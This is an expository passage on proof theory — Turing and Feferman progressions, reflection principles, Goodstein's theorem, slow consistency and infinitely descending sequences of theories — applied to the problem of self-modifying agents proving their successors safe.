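### Turing's theorem at level ω+1

Turing wanted to know how far one could overcome Gödel's incompleteness theorems by repeatedly adding new axioms. He accepted that no purely mechanical system could prove every truth about numbers, but he hoped to confine the non-mechanical part of a proof to judging whether a name for an ordinal is correct.

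His main positive result concerns statements of the form "every number x has the property P", where a machine can check whether any given x has P. For each true statement of this form, there is a correct name for ω+1 such that the theory at that level proves the statement. One of his examples was Fermat's last theorem, which was unproved in 1939. It has this form if each x codes four positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and P is the property that a^n + b^n does not equal c^n.

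The proof uses a program e that refers to its own code. When e receives a number n, it checks whether P holds for every number from 0 to n. If so, e outputs the ordinary name for n. Otherwise, it outputs suc(lim(e)).

1. If the statement is true, e outputs the names of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and lim(e) is a correct name for ω.
2. If the statement is false, e outputs suc(lim(e)) from some point on. The theory at lim(e) then contains the theory above it, proves its own consistency, and is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.
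3. So if the theory at lim(e) is consistent, the statement is true. PA can prove this implication, because the reasoning in line 2 is elementary.
4. The theory at suc(lim(e)) proves that the theory at lim(e) is consistent. It therefore proves the statement.

Trusting a high enough level is not enough to establish Fermat's last theorem. To trust the theory at suc(lim(e)), we must first know that the name is correct, and it is correct only if e never finds a counterexample. Turing wrote that a completeness theorem of this sort is "of no value", because whoever accepts the name has already assumed the theorem being proved.

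The Stanford Encyclopedia's account adds that the proof doesn't use the infinitely many axioms below ω. The same trick works at the bottom of the stack. One can describe a list of axioms as "the axioms of T_0, together with 0 = 1 if some number lacks P". If every number has P, this is a roundabout description of T_0. PA proves that if the theory described this way is consistent, then every number has P. The trick uses level ω+1 only because ω is the first level at which the definition of the stack allows a roundabout description.

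Programmers who gave an agent such a name without knowing whether the statement was true would be taking a risk, because the agent's theory is sound if the statement is true and inconsistent if it is false. Programmers who knew it was true could add it to T_0 and use an ordinary name for the level.

The theorem also shows that an ordinal alone does not determine a theory. Walsh (2020) points out in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis* that even "level ω+1" is ambiguous until we fix a system of names. T_ω has the same theorems under every correct name for ω, but the soundness schema at the next level mentions a particular program for recognising the axioms of T_ω. Two programs may recognise the same axioms although T_ω cannot prove that they do.

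### Feferman's progressions

Turing also hoped to reach the true statements of the form "for every x there is a y with the property P(x, y)". He used a weaker version of the soundness schema, with the axiom □A → A for each sentence A but none for formulas with a free variable. Feferman showed in 1962 that even the unrestricted form of this version isn't enough to reach them all.

This is because each axiom of this kind follows from A if the lower theory T_β proves A, and otherwise from the true statement "no number codes a proof of A in T_β", which has the form Turing had already treated. All the levels together therefore prove only what we could derive from T_0 and the true statements of that form, and some true statements with "for every" followed by "there is" can't be derived from these. The argument fails for the axioms with a variable, because one such axiom covers φ(0), φ(1), φ(2)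 and so on, and T_β may prove some of these sentences and not others.

The agents in the stack need the full soundness schema. Feferman proved that with this schema, every true sentence of arithmetic is a theorem at some level below ω^(ω^(ω+1)), under some correct name for that level. His proof is notoriously hard, but Pakhomov and colleagues give a shorter one in three steps.

In the first step, they assign each sentence A a computable ordering that has no endless descent exactly when A is true. The construction is based on a search for a complete refutation of A, which may be infinite. The partial attempts form a tree, and A is false exactly when the tree has an endless branch. The ordering places every attempt after all the attempts that extend it, so an endless branch becomes an endless descent.

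The second step shows that PA proves A if we add induction along this ordering. Induction along an ordering is the principle that if an element has a property whenever all earlier elements have it, then every element has it.

The third step shows that a stack of theories built along the ordering proves this induction principle. Suppose a property passes from all earlier elements to the next one, and the theory at position b proves, for each c before b, that c has the property. A theory higher up contains the soundness schema for the theory at b, so it can conclude that every c before b has the property, and therefore that b does too. The full proof requires PA to establish that all the levels behave this way, and Pakhomov and colleagues use Löb's theorem to show that it does.

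So the stack along this ordering does prove A. But the ordering is free of endless descents only if A is true, so someone who doesn't know whether A is true has no reason to trust the stack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, recognising a suitable name is always at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true.

Pakhomov and colleagues also calculate how long the orderings have to be. For a true sentence with 2n+1 alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", beginning with "for every", an ordering with the pattern ω^n+1 is enough. For three blocks, for example, ω+1 is enough. This is close to the best possible, because for each n some true sentence with only 2n blocks is not provable along any ordering with the pattern ω^n or a shorter one. These bounds apply when the stack can use any computable ordering that PA proves to be an ordering. With names from Kleene's system,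 the levels may need to be somewhat higher.

If such low levels are enough for every truth of arithmetic, the height at which a sentence first becomes provable can't measure the sentence's depth. Walsh reports that a height can be misleadingly low or misleadingly high. Kreisel showed that, for any theory of the usual kind, induction along a sufficiently odd description of ω proves the theory consistent. Beklemishev showed that, for any such theory and any computable ordinal, the ordinal has an odd description along which induction does not prove the theory consistent.

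The trouble disappears in practice when logicians use the ordinary names, such as sums of powers of ω, but nobody has a precise definition of "ordinary". This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank theories by strength. It matters less to someone building an agent, who needs only one system of names with a convincing proof that it allows no endless descent.

One could also try to fix a single system of names for all the computable ordinals and extend the stack along it. Feferman showed that some choices of system yield every truth of arithmetic. But according to Walsh, identifying such a choice is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic.

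### Climbing only along orderings already proved safe

Kreisel suggested a rule to restrict the choice of names. Someone who accepts T_0 may accept T_α only after a theory they already accept has proved that the ordering named by α has no endless descent. Logicians call such an ordering well-founded and a progression that follows this rule autonomous. *Truth and Turing* describes autonomous progressions as having "a more self-justifying flavour". The rule blocks Turing's trick, because nobody could use his special name for ω until an accepted theory had proved that the search for a counterexample never succeeds.

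Arithmetic can't express in a single sentence that an ordering is well-founded, since this is a claim about all sets of numbers. The nearest thing it can prove is induction along the ordering for each formula. Under the ordinary names, PA proves this for every ordinal below ε_0 but not for ε_0 itself. Someone who starts from PA can therefore climb at once to any level below ε_0, such as T_(ω^ω). The ordinals γ that satisfy ω^γ = γ are written ε_0, ε_1, ε_2, ... in increasing order, and T_α proves induction for the ordinals below ε_α. From the levels below ε_0 one can climb to any level below ε_(ε_0), from those to any level below ε_(ε_(ε_0)), and so on, but this never reaches the first ordinal α for which ε_α = α.

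In the mid-1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently applied the rule to theories about sets of numbers as well as numbers, in which one can state directly that an ordering is well-founded. The sets come in levels, and the definition of a set may refer only to sets at lower levels. This restriction reflects a view called predicativism, which rejects any definition that refers to a collection containing the thing it defines. Feferman and Schütte found that the stack can reach every height below an ordinal now called Γ_0, but not Γ_0 itself.

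To define Γ_0, let φ_0(β) be ω^β. Let φ_1 list the ordinals that φ_0 leaves unchanged, ε_0, ε_1, ε_2 and so on. Let φ_2 list the ordinals that φ_1 leaves unchanged, so that φ_2(0) is the first α for which ε_α = α. For each α > 0, φ_α lists the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave unchanged. Γ_0 is the first ordinal γ for which φ_γ(0) = γ. It cannot be reached from smaller ordinals using addition and these functions.

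Γ_0 limits a person who starts from arithmetic and accepts only what this rule allows. Programmers who accept ZFC can use much higher levels, because ZFC proves that far longer computable orderings are well-founded. But every theory has a limit of this kind, by Turing's argument about names. If we list all the computable orderings that a sound theory proves to be well-founded and join them end to end, the result is also computable and well-founded. The theory can't prove that the result is well-founded, because it is longer than everything on the list. To start an agent at that level, the programmers would need grounds for trust that the theory doesn't provide.

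An agent in the stack can't apply the climbing rule to itself. Even if an agent in T_0 has proved that an ordering of length α is well-founded, it can't build a successor in T_α by the general argument, because it would need a proof in T_0 that T_α is sound. So the programmers have to do all the climbing before the agent starts.

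## How much does each generation lose?

Every agent in the stack keeps the theorems of the base theory, T_0. If a parent reasons in T_(n+1), its child reasons in T_n and loses the parent's theorems that depend on the soundness schema of T_n, such as Con(T_n).

A child doesn't have to lose the particular results that its parent has already proved. Suppose an agent in T_1 has proved a sentence ψ that T_0 cannot prove. It can build a successor that reasons in T_0 with ψ as an extra axiom, because T_1 proves this theory sound:

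1. If T_0 + ψ proves φ(k), then T_0 proves ψ → φ(k).
2. By the soundness schema of T_0, ψ → φ(k) is so.
3. T_1 proves ψ, so φ(k) is so.

The parent can hand on any finite list of theorems like this by joining them into one sentence. Later generations can pass the list down the whole stack, since T_6 + ψ proves T_5 + ψ sound by the same three lines. But the parent cannot hand on the whole soundness schema, which has infinitely many axioms. With it the child would reason in T_1 again, which the parent cannot approve. So the child keeps the theorems its parent has proved but lacks the schema it would need to prove more of the same kind.

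### A theorem about whole numbers that PA cannot prove

The usual example of such a loss outside logic is a theorem that Reuben Goodstein published in 1944. Choose a number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Goodstein's theorem states that the sequence reaches 0 whatever the starting number. From 3 it is short:

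| Base | Term | Term written in the base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows why every sequence ends. Changing the base leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 lowers it, so the ordinals keep decreasing. A decreasing sequence of ordinals must be finite.

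The sequence that starts from 4 is much longer. Since 4 = 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60, 83 and 109. The sequence reaches 0 when the base is 2^402,653,184 × 402,653,184 − 1. This is one less than the final clock reading for level ω³ in the earlier table of generations, because the ordinals fall in nearly the same way in both cases.

PA proves that the sequence ends for each particular starting number, since a long enough calculation settles it. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove that it ends for every starting number. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) argues that Goodstein could easily have proved such a result himself. His paper was originally called "A note on Gentzen's theorem", after Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that PA is consistent, which uses induction up to ε_0. Goodstein had shown that a statement about his sequences is equivalent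 to there being no infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε_0, but he removed the passage about the statement's unprovability before publication.

### What one soundness schema adds

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft states, as an unchecked claim, that PA with one soundness schema proves Goodstein's theorem. The claim is correct. It follows from a theorem Kreisel and Lévy published in 1968, which states that adding PA's soundness schema to PA gives the same theorems as adding induction up to ε_0 for every formula. Their theorem also shows how large one step of the stack over PA is.

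The soundness schema for PA yields induction up to ε_0 as follows. Let the towers be ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. For any formula φ and any k, PA proves induction for φ up to the k-th tower. Each higher tower requires ordinary induction on a more complicated formula, but the proofs all follow one pattern. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* observes that a simple program can write out the proof when given φ and k. PA can verify that this program always produces a valid proof, so it proves "for every k, PA proves induction for φ up to the k-th tower". The soundness schema removes "PA proves" from this sentence. Every ordinal below ε_0 lies below some tower, so this gives induction for φ up to ε_0.

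In the other direction, one rewrites a proof in PA as an infinite tree. A step in the tree may conclude that φ holds of every number from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, which makes the induction axioms unnecessary. The tree may still contain lemmas more complicated than its conclusion. Logicians remove these in rounds, each of which simplifies the remaining lemmas and raises the height of the tree exponentially. A proof in PA needs only finitely many rounds, so the height stays below ε_0. In a tree without such lemmas, every line consists of parts of the conclusion, so one formula can define truth for all the lines. Induction on the height, which needs at most induction up to ε_0, then shows that every line is true.

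Goodstein's theorem needs only one axiom of the schema. PA proves that for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m ends, and the axiom removes the inner "PA proves". *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) reports that PA proves a more general version of the theorem equivalent to a single sentence. In this version, the base may rise by larger amounts, following any rule of a simple computable kind. The sentence is that whenever PA proves that some number has a property a machine can check, such a number exists. A parent in T_1 could therefore give a child in PA either Goodstein's theorem or this whole sentence as an extra axiom.

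### Proof-theoretic ordinals

Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal. Walsh describes it informally as the least ordinal along which induction suffices to prove the theory consistent. For theories that can express statements about sets of numbers, Walsh (2021), *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis*, defines it exactly as the smallest ordinal at least as long as every computable ordering that the theory proves well-founded. For a theory of arithmetic, the corresponding measure is how far the theory proves induction for every formula, using the standard notation for ordinals.

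The limits on induction given earlier for the stack over PA are therefore its ordinals, ε_0 for PA and ε_n for T_n. T_1, for example, proves induction up to ε_0, then up to ω^(ε_0+1), then up to ω raised to that power, and so on. The first ordinal above all of these is ε_1. PA climbs in the same way, starting from ω. Ulf Schmerl worked out the general correspondence in the 1970s, and *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) describes his formula as a useful tool for calculating the ordinals of theories of arithmetic. A generation that steps down from level 7 to level 6 goes from ε_7 to ε_6. Nobody can yet give the ordinals for the stack that Fallenstein and Soares build on ZFC, because the methods do not yet work even for the full theory of sets of whole numbers, which is much weaker than ZFC.

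The ordinal also limits which programs a theory can prove will always halt. Let F_0(n) be n + 1, and let F_(α+1)(n) be the result of applying F_α n + 1 times, starting from n. At a limit ordinal, F uses the ordinal's n-th approximation, as the generation clock did. Then F_1(n) is 2n + 1, F_2(n) is 2^(n+1) × (n+1) − 1, and F_3 grows like a tower of exponents. For each particular ordinal α below ε_0, PA proves that F_α has a value for every n. T_1 also proves this for F_(ε_0), but PA does not, and F_(ε_0) eventually exceeds every computable function that PA proves to be defined everywhere. With the approximations that Friedman and colleagues use, F_(ε_0)(0) is 1 and F_(ε_0)(1) is 3, but F_(ε_0)(2) is too large to write as any tower of exponents that would fit in the observable universe.

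### Adding only consistency

A stack can have much smaller steps if each level adds only one sentence, which states that the level below is consistent. Let C_0 be PA and let C_(n+1) be C_n together with Con(C_n). Turing studied stacks of this kind, and they extend to infinite levels as before. *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (2024) defines them by the same clauses as the stack of soundness schemas, except that each level adds a consistency statement instead of a soundness schema.

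If a single observation would reveal that a goal had failed, an agent needs to know only that C_n is consistent to trust its proofs of safety. Suppose Safe(b) has the form "for every step x, P(x)", where a machine can check P. If C_n proved Safe(b) and it were false, P would fail at some step x. C_n could prove this failure by calculation, so it would be inconsistent. An agent reasoning in C_(n+1) has the axiom Con(C_n), so it can conclude that whatever C_n proves safe is safe. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) uses the same fact, that consistency implies soundness for statements of this form.

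"The temperature never exceeds 90 degrees" is such a goal if a program can simulate the surroundings. "The shipment arrives eventually" is not, because no single moment shows that it will never arrive, and a consistent theory can prove that it arrives when it doesn't. For example, PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves a false statement of this kind. Adding a deadline makes the goal suitable, because a missed deadline shows that the goal has failed. Comparisons of expected utility, which the agents of Fallenstein and Soares use, also qualify if a program can compute both values to any accuracy, because a precise enough calculation will then show when the act is worse than the fallback.

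No level of this stack proves Goodstein's theorem. All the added axioms are true sentences of the form "for every x, P(x)". Suppose PA with such an axiom proves that a program f always halts. Then PA alone proves that if we run f while searching for a number for which P fails, either f or the search will stop. Since no such number exists, f always stops, within a time that PA can bound. So the functions that PA can prove total with the new axiom grow no faster than those it can prove total without it. By the usual measure, a consistency step loses nothing, since PA and PA + Con(PA) both have the ordinal ε_0. According to *A Note on Iterated Consistency* (2017), a finer kind of ordinal that counts consistency steps is particularly suitable for theories such as PA + Con(PA).

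The soundness schema is stronger than a great many consistency steps. T_1 proves that if C_β is consistent for every β below α, then so is C_α. A contradiction in C_α would use only finitely many of its consistency axioms, and the one with the highest level β implies the others, so PA would prove that C_β is inconsistent. By the soundness schema, C_β would really be inconsistent, contrary to the assumption. Since T_1 has induction up to every ordinal below ε_1, it proves C_α consistent for each α below ε_1.

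An agent in T_1 with suitable goals can therefore have more than one further generation of descendants. It can build a successor in C_1000 or C_(ε_0), and later descendants can continue down from there. Each of the seven rewrites in Fallenstein and Soares's example uses up a whole level, so an agent that takes smaller steps can have more than seven, even if every descendant keeps all of ZFC.

Goals of other forms allow a similar descent. The parent can pass on the schema's axiom for the formula Safe, then the corresponding axiom for the enlarged theory, and so on, any finite number of times. Each of these axioms is a theorem of T_1. The parent must still choose the number of repetitions, or an ordinal, when it leaves T_1, so the line of descendants remains finite.

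### Slow consistency

To approve a successor, a parent must at least be able to prove the successor's theory consistent, as long as the successor uses ordinary proofs and the parent can prove at least one act unsafe. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that this act is safe. So if the parent can prove that every act the successor's theory proves safe really is safe, it can also prove that the theory is consistent.

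Friedman and colleagues found a smaller step by changing what counts as a proof. Con(PA) is equivalent to "for every x, IΣ_x is consistent", since a contradiction in PA would already appear in one of these fragments. Their slow consistency statement is:

for every x, if the calculation of F_(ε_0)(x) halts, then IΣ_x is consistent.

The calculation always halts, so the condition excludes nothing. But PA cannot prove that the calculation always halts, so it might be unable to derive Con(PA) from slow consistency.

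PA does not prove slow consistency. If it did, some fragment IΣ_k would prove it too, since a proof uses only finitely many axioms. IΣ_k also proves that the calculation of F_(ε_0)(k) halts, because the calculation is finite. IΣ_k would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

PA with slow consistency does not prove Con(PA) either. Friedman and colleagues construct a model of PA with extra elements after the ordinary whole numbers, in which some fragment IΣ_x contains a contradiction. But x is one of the extra elements, and F_(ε_0)(x) has no value in the model, so the slow consistency statement is true there and Con(PA) is false. PA with slow consistency therefore lies strictly between PA and PA + Con(PA). However, if the condition restricts the size of the proof instead of the fragment, so that no proof smaller than u leads to a contradiction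 whenever F_(ε_0)(u) has a value, PA can already prove the statement.

Friedman and colleagues conjectured that one could repeat slow consistency along the ordinals below ε_0 without reaching Con(PA). Freund (2016), in *Slow Reflection*, proved this, and also that exactly ε_0 slow steps make one ordinary consistency step. Henk and Pakhomov (2016), in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, independently found the same number. Small changes to the definition of slow consistency can change this number. If the halting of F_(ε_0)(x) guarantees the consistency of IΣ_(x+2) instead of IΣ_x, then ω steps are enough. Henk and Pakhomov also define a version that needs only two steps, which they compare to a square root.

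Slow steps would be of little use to an agent. Freund defines a slow proof as an ordinary proof in a fragment of PA together with the written-out value of F_(ε_0) for that fragment. A successor that had to supply this value with each proof could never use more than the weakest fragments, because the later values are too large to write down. An agent in PA can already approve a successor in any of those weak fragments. Slow proofs also do not avoid the Löbian obstacle, because slow provability obeys the same laws as ordinary provability, including Löb's theorem.

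Higher in the stack, these slow steps are no smaller than ordinary ones. T_1 proves that F_(ε_0) always has a value, so it proves that slow consistency and ordinary consistency are equivalent. A slow step from T_1 would need a faster-growing function. Walsh proves a general result for theories with finitely many axioms. It covers any computable method of strengthening theories that preserves their order, meaning that if one theory is at least as strong as another, it remains so after both are strengthened. For strong enough theories, such a method adds either nothing or at least the theory's consistency.

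### Longer proofs

A child can still prove many of its parent's theorems, but its proofs may have to be much longer. Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger theory can shorten some proofs by as much as any given computable function. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof of a later version by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, about adding a single axiom σ. If each proof is coded as a number, so that a proof with n characters has a code of about 2^n, then some sentence has a proof with σ whose code is smaller than the logarithm of the code of its shortest proof without σ. The code of the proof with σ is thus smaller than the number of characters in the one without it. If the proof with σ has 50 characters, the one without it has more than about 2^50, or a quadrillion.

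Some more natural sentences are affected too. Let Con_n(T) state that no proof in T with at most n symbols leads to a contradiction. A theory that proves Con(T) can derive Con_n(T) by substituting n for a variable, so its proof is about as long as n written in binary. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) compares this with Harvey Friedman's result that T's own proof of Con_n(T) needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. For n = 10^100, the parent's proof contains a 333-digit binary number and a few more lines. If ε were 1/10, the child's proof would need at least ten billion symbols.

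Stronger induction can shorten proofs even when it adds no new theorems of a given form. IΣ_1 and primitive recursive arithmetic prove the same statements of the form "for every x there is a y with P(x, y)", but IΣ_1 has super-exponentially shorter proofs of some of its theorems, according to *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*.

The parent can recover some of the lost brevity by proving general lemmas and handing them on as axioms, which shortens every later proof that uses them. It can also give the child Parikh's rule, which lets the child infer A from a proof of □A. Henk and Pakhomov recall that the rule gives PA no new theorems but makes some proofs much shorter. PA cannot prove that the rule adds no theorems, but T_1 can, because the soundness schema implies that if PA proves □A, then PA also proves A.

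### Goals that an agent might actually have

How much an agent loses by giving up the higher levels depends on the form of its goals. If it has to bring something about by a deadline, in an environment that a program can simulate, then a finite calculation can verify every true claim about the outcome. PA proves all such claims, and the higher levels can only shorten the proofs. If the agent has to keep something from ever happening, the general argument for approving a successor needs only the successor's consistency, so the agent can descend by the smaller steps and have many more generations.

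Open-ended goals such as "every request eventually gets an answer" are more demanding because they need soundness for statements of the same form as Goodstein's theorem. PA is still strong enough for nearly all ordinary software. It can prove that a program always halts whenever it can prove that the running time stays below F_α for some α below ε_0, and no useful program runs for longer than that. Henk and Pakhomov remark that elementary arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, can formalise almost all finitary mathematics outside logic.

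But PA can fail to prove that even a fast program always halts. Take a program that receives a number n, checks every proof in PA with at most n symbols, and halts if none of them ends in a contradiction, but otherwise runs forever. It always halts, and its running time grows only exponentially, but PA cannot prove that it always halts, because this is equivalent to Con(PA). An agent that runs factories or routes parcels is unlikely to need such a program, but one that builds successors needs to reason about programs that check proofs, so the loss would affect that reasoning first.

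## Can the limit be removed by an endless or unspecified descent?

A stack runs out because it has a lowest level, and ordinal levels run out because no sequence of ordinals decreases forever. Several people have tried to do without the lowest level. One approach uses an endless sequence of theories, in which the first agent reasons in E_0, its successor in E_1, and so on, and each theory proves that the next one is sound, or at least consistent. The index now rises from parent to successor, and no theory is the last. Another approach keeps a finite stack but leaves its height unspecified.

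### Each theory trusts the next

In the simplest endless sequence, each theory E_n consists of PA and the soundness schema of E_(n+1). This definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma turns it into a legitimate list of axioms. If the theories were consistent, every agent could approve its successor by the proof given earlier for the stack, and the line of successors would never end.

The theories E_0, E_1, E_2 and so on, each with a soundness schema for the next, are inconsistent. Suppose E_0 proves a contradiction. If we add 1 to every index in the proof, we get a proof of a contradiction in E_1, because the axioms of E_1 refer to E_2 exactly as the axioms of E_0 refer to E_1. PA can verify this translation, so PA proves that if E_1 is consistent, then E_0 is too. But E_0 proves that E_1 is consistent, because this is an instance of its soundness schema. So E_0 proves its own consistency,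 and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The same argument shows that every E_n is inconsistent.

The translation assumes that the circular definition determines the theories completely, so that shifting the whole sequence by one place makes no difference. Stiennon, in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, writes up a proof of this by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein. PA proves that any two sequences satisfying such a definition have the same theorems. This uniqueness also gives a shorter proof of the result, because a sequence of inconsistent theories satisfies the definition and is therefore the only solution.

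A direct version of the argument shows exactly what goes wrong. Let I be the sentence "every E_n is inconsistent".

1. Suppose that PA proves I.
2. Each E_n contains PA, so E_n proves that E_(n+1) is inconsistent.
3. E_n also has the axiom that if E_(n+1) proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. So E_n proves 0 = 1.
4. Lines 1 to 3 hold for every n, and PA can carry them out. So PA proves □_PA I → I.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I.

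The argument uses only one axiom of each schema, the one stating that the next theory is consistent. So even if each theory in an endless sequence proves only the consistency of the next, the theories can be consistent only if PA cannot prove that every theory in the sequence does this.

A program can list such a sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent, but PA cannot prove that this holds all the way down the sequence. Haim Gaifman once asked whether a program could do this, and *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, by Mateusz Łełyk and James Walsh, credits the answer to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. The result was already in a 1985 textbook by Smoryński.

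### A test that never fails

Marcello Herreshoff's repair, in the 2013 draft on tiling agents, attaches a condition to the trust. E_n now consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom:

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, then whatever E_(n+1) proves about φ is so.

ZF is the set theory ZFC without the axiom of choice. For any particular n, PA can check by calculation whether n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, no number does, so each E_n proves that n does not code one and therefore has the whole soundness schema of E_(n+1). But PA cannot prove that no number codes such a proof, since that would prove that ZF is consistent. The argument with Löb's theorem therefore fails at line 4.

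The proof that the theories are consistent asks what would happen if the test failed.

1. Work in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction.
2. The condition in the axioms of E_n is then false, and PA can refute it. So E_n has the same theorems as PA.
3. E_(n−1) is therefore level 1 of the ordinary stack over PA, E_(n−2) is level 2, and E_0 is level n.
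4. ZF proves that every finite level of that stack is consistent, so E_0 is consistent.

ZF therefore proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then E_0 is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if E_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. Suppose E_0 were inconsistent. Then ZF would prove that E_0 is inconsistent, since the contradiction can be checked by calculation. ZF would therefore prove its own consistency, and so would itself be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, E_0 is too, and so are the later theories, because E_0 proves all their theorems.

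The drawback is that every E_n proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let C be the sentence that ZF is consistent, and add C to each theory in the sequence. With C as an axiom, every test passes. If E_(n+1) + C were inconsistent, E_(n+1) would prove that C is false. Since E_n trusts E_(n+1), C would then be false, which contradicts the axiom C in E_n + C. E_n + C therefore proves that E_(n+1) + C is consistent, and this time PA can prove that this happens for every n. By the argument above, every E_n + C is inconsistent, so every E_n refutes C.

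An agent in E_0 would thus be certain that a search for a contradiction in ZF will succeed. If somebody offered it the plan "search until you find one, and then achieve the goal", it could prove that the plan works, and it would search forever.

Albert Visser found a sequence with the same strength and flaw in 1988. Łełyk and Walsh reproduce it with a test on ZF much like Herreshoff's, and they note that Visser's theories prove false statements of the form "some number has property P", where a machine can check whether a given number has P.

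The same trade appears if one replaces soundness schemas with truth predicates. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers an endless series of languages, in which each can describe truth for the later ones. Without a test, the system appears to be inconsistent. With Herreshoff's test it is unsound, because of the philosopher Stephen Yablo's paradox about an endless list of sentences, each of which asserts that all the later ones are false. If one of them were true, the next would be false, but what the next one asserts would be true. So the system refutes every sentence. But if they are all false, then what each one asserts is true.

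### The agent that puts off pressing a button

A cleverer test would not have avoided the falsehood. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about every endless sequence of theories in which each theory extends PA and proves the next one sound. All models of these theories are nonstandard, meaning that they contain extra elements besides the ordinary whole numbers. The ordinary whole numbers therefore do not satisfy any of the theories, so each theory proves something false about them.

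The name comes from a story about a line of agents whose goal is that one of them eventually presses a button. Suppose agent n presses the button unless E_n proves that some later agent will press it.

1. E_n proves that if agent n+1 presses the button, then some agent after agent n presses it.
2. If agent n+1 does not press it, then E_(n+1) proves that some agent after agent n+1 will. E_n trusts E_(n+1), so it concludes that some agent after agent n+1 will press the button.
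3. In both cases some agent after agent n presses the button. E_n has now proved this, so agent n leaves the button alone.

The same reasoning applies to every agent, so nobody ever presses the button. Every theory in the sequence proves the false statement that somebody will. In a model of E_n, the press happens at a time step larger than every ordinary natural number.

A finite stack doesn't have this problem. The agent at level 0 has no successor to rely on, so it presses the button, and every earlier agent was right to leave the task to a later one. A deadline has the same effect on an endless line, since the last agent before the deadline cannot pass the task on.

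One commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found the paradox hard to take seriously because they thought it unreasonable to demand correct answers in infinite decision problems. This is a fair point about buttons, since designers can impose deadlines. It is a less convincing defence of the theories, because E_n proves the false statement whether or not anyone builds a button, and an agent that reasons in E_n may rely on that statement for some other purpose. The theorem assumes that a formula of arithmetic can describe the whole sequence, but every sequence that a program can produce meets this condition.

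### A sound sequence with less trust

Endless sequences of sound theories are possible if each theory trusts the next only on simpler statements. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one that Fallenstein and Paul Christiano constructed in December 2013. E_n consists of PA and a single further axiom:

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then E_(n+1) is consistent.

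The consistency proof is the same as for Herreshoff's sequence, except that a contradiction in ZFC would now make E_0 a level of the stack that adds only consistency statements. Every E_(n+1) is consistent, so the axiom that E_n adds to PA is true. PA's axioms are also true, so every E_n is sound.

As with the smaller steps, a proof of consistency is enough if a single observation would reveal that the goal had failed. Fallenstein's example is the goal of not destroying the world, in a world that a computer could simulate. An agent with this kind of goal can build a successor in E_1, which can build one in E_2, and so on, with no limit on the number of generations.

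Each generation still loses something, because E_n proves that E_(n+1) is consistent and E_(n+1) can't prove this. But the proof-theoretic ordinal, the usual measure of a theory's strength, doesn't keep falling. Since E_n proves everything that E_(n+1) proves, the ordinals can never rise along the sequence, and they can fall only finitely often. Fallenstein correctly conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA. The added axioms are all true statements of the form "for every x, P(x)", which leave the ordinal unchanged.

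The construction does not need set theory. Fallenstein also considers a test for whether n codes a contradiction in E_0 itself. If E_0 were inconsistent, it would have the same theorems as PA with some finite number of consistency steps, so that finite level would be inconsistent too. Anyone who accepts all the finite levels should therefore accept E_0.

### How much trust can an endless sequence carry?

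Łełyk and Walsh find the boundary between full trust, which forces the theories to be unsound, and trust on simple statements, which does not. They call a theory m-consistent if it is consistent with every true sentence made of m alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", beginning with "for every" and followed by a condition that a machine can check. Any sentence of this form with up to m + 1 blocks that an m-consistent theory proves is true. The trust therefore covers one more block than the name suggests, as the table shows.

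| Each theory proves that the next is | The next theory is then right about | Endless computable sequence of such theories |
|---|---|---|
| 0-consistent, which is ordinary consistency | "for every x, P(x)" | exists |
| 1-consistent | "for every x there is a y with P(x, y)" | exists |
| 2-consistent | "for every x there is a y such that for every z, P(x, y, z)" | impossible |

The sequence for 1-consistency uses a different test, based on a strong theory U that asserts every finite number of 1-consistency steps above the base theory. A number n passes if, whenever a proof in U with code at most n proves a statement of the form "there is an x with P(x)", that statement is true. An agent can verify that n passes by finding an x for each such statement, but PA cannot prove that every n passes. If the base theory is sound, so are all the theories in the sequence, since their added axioms are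 true.

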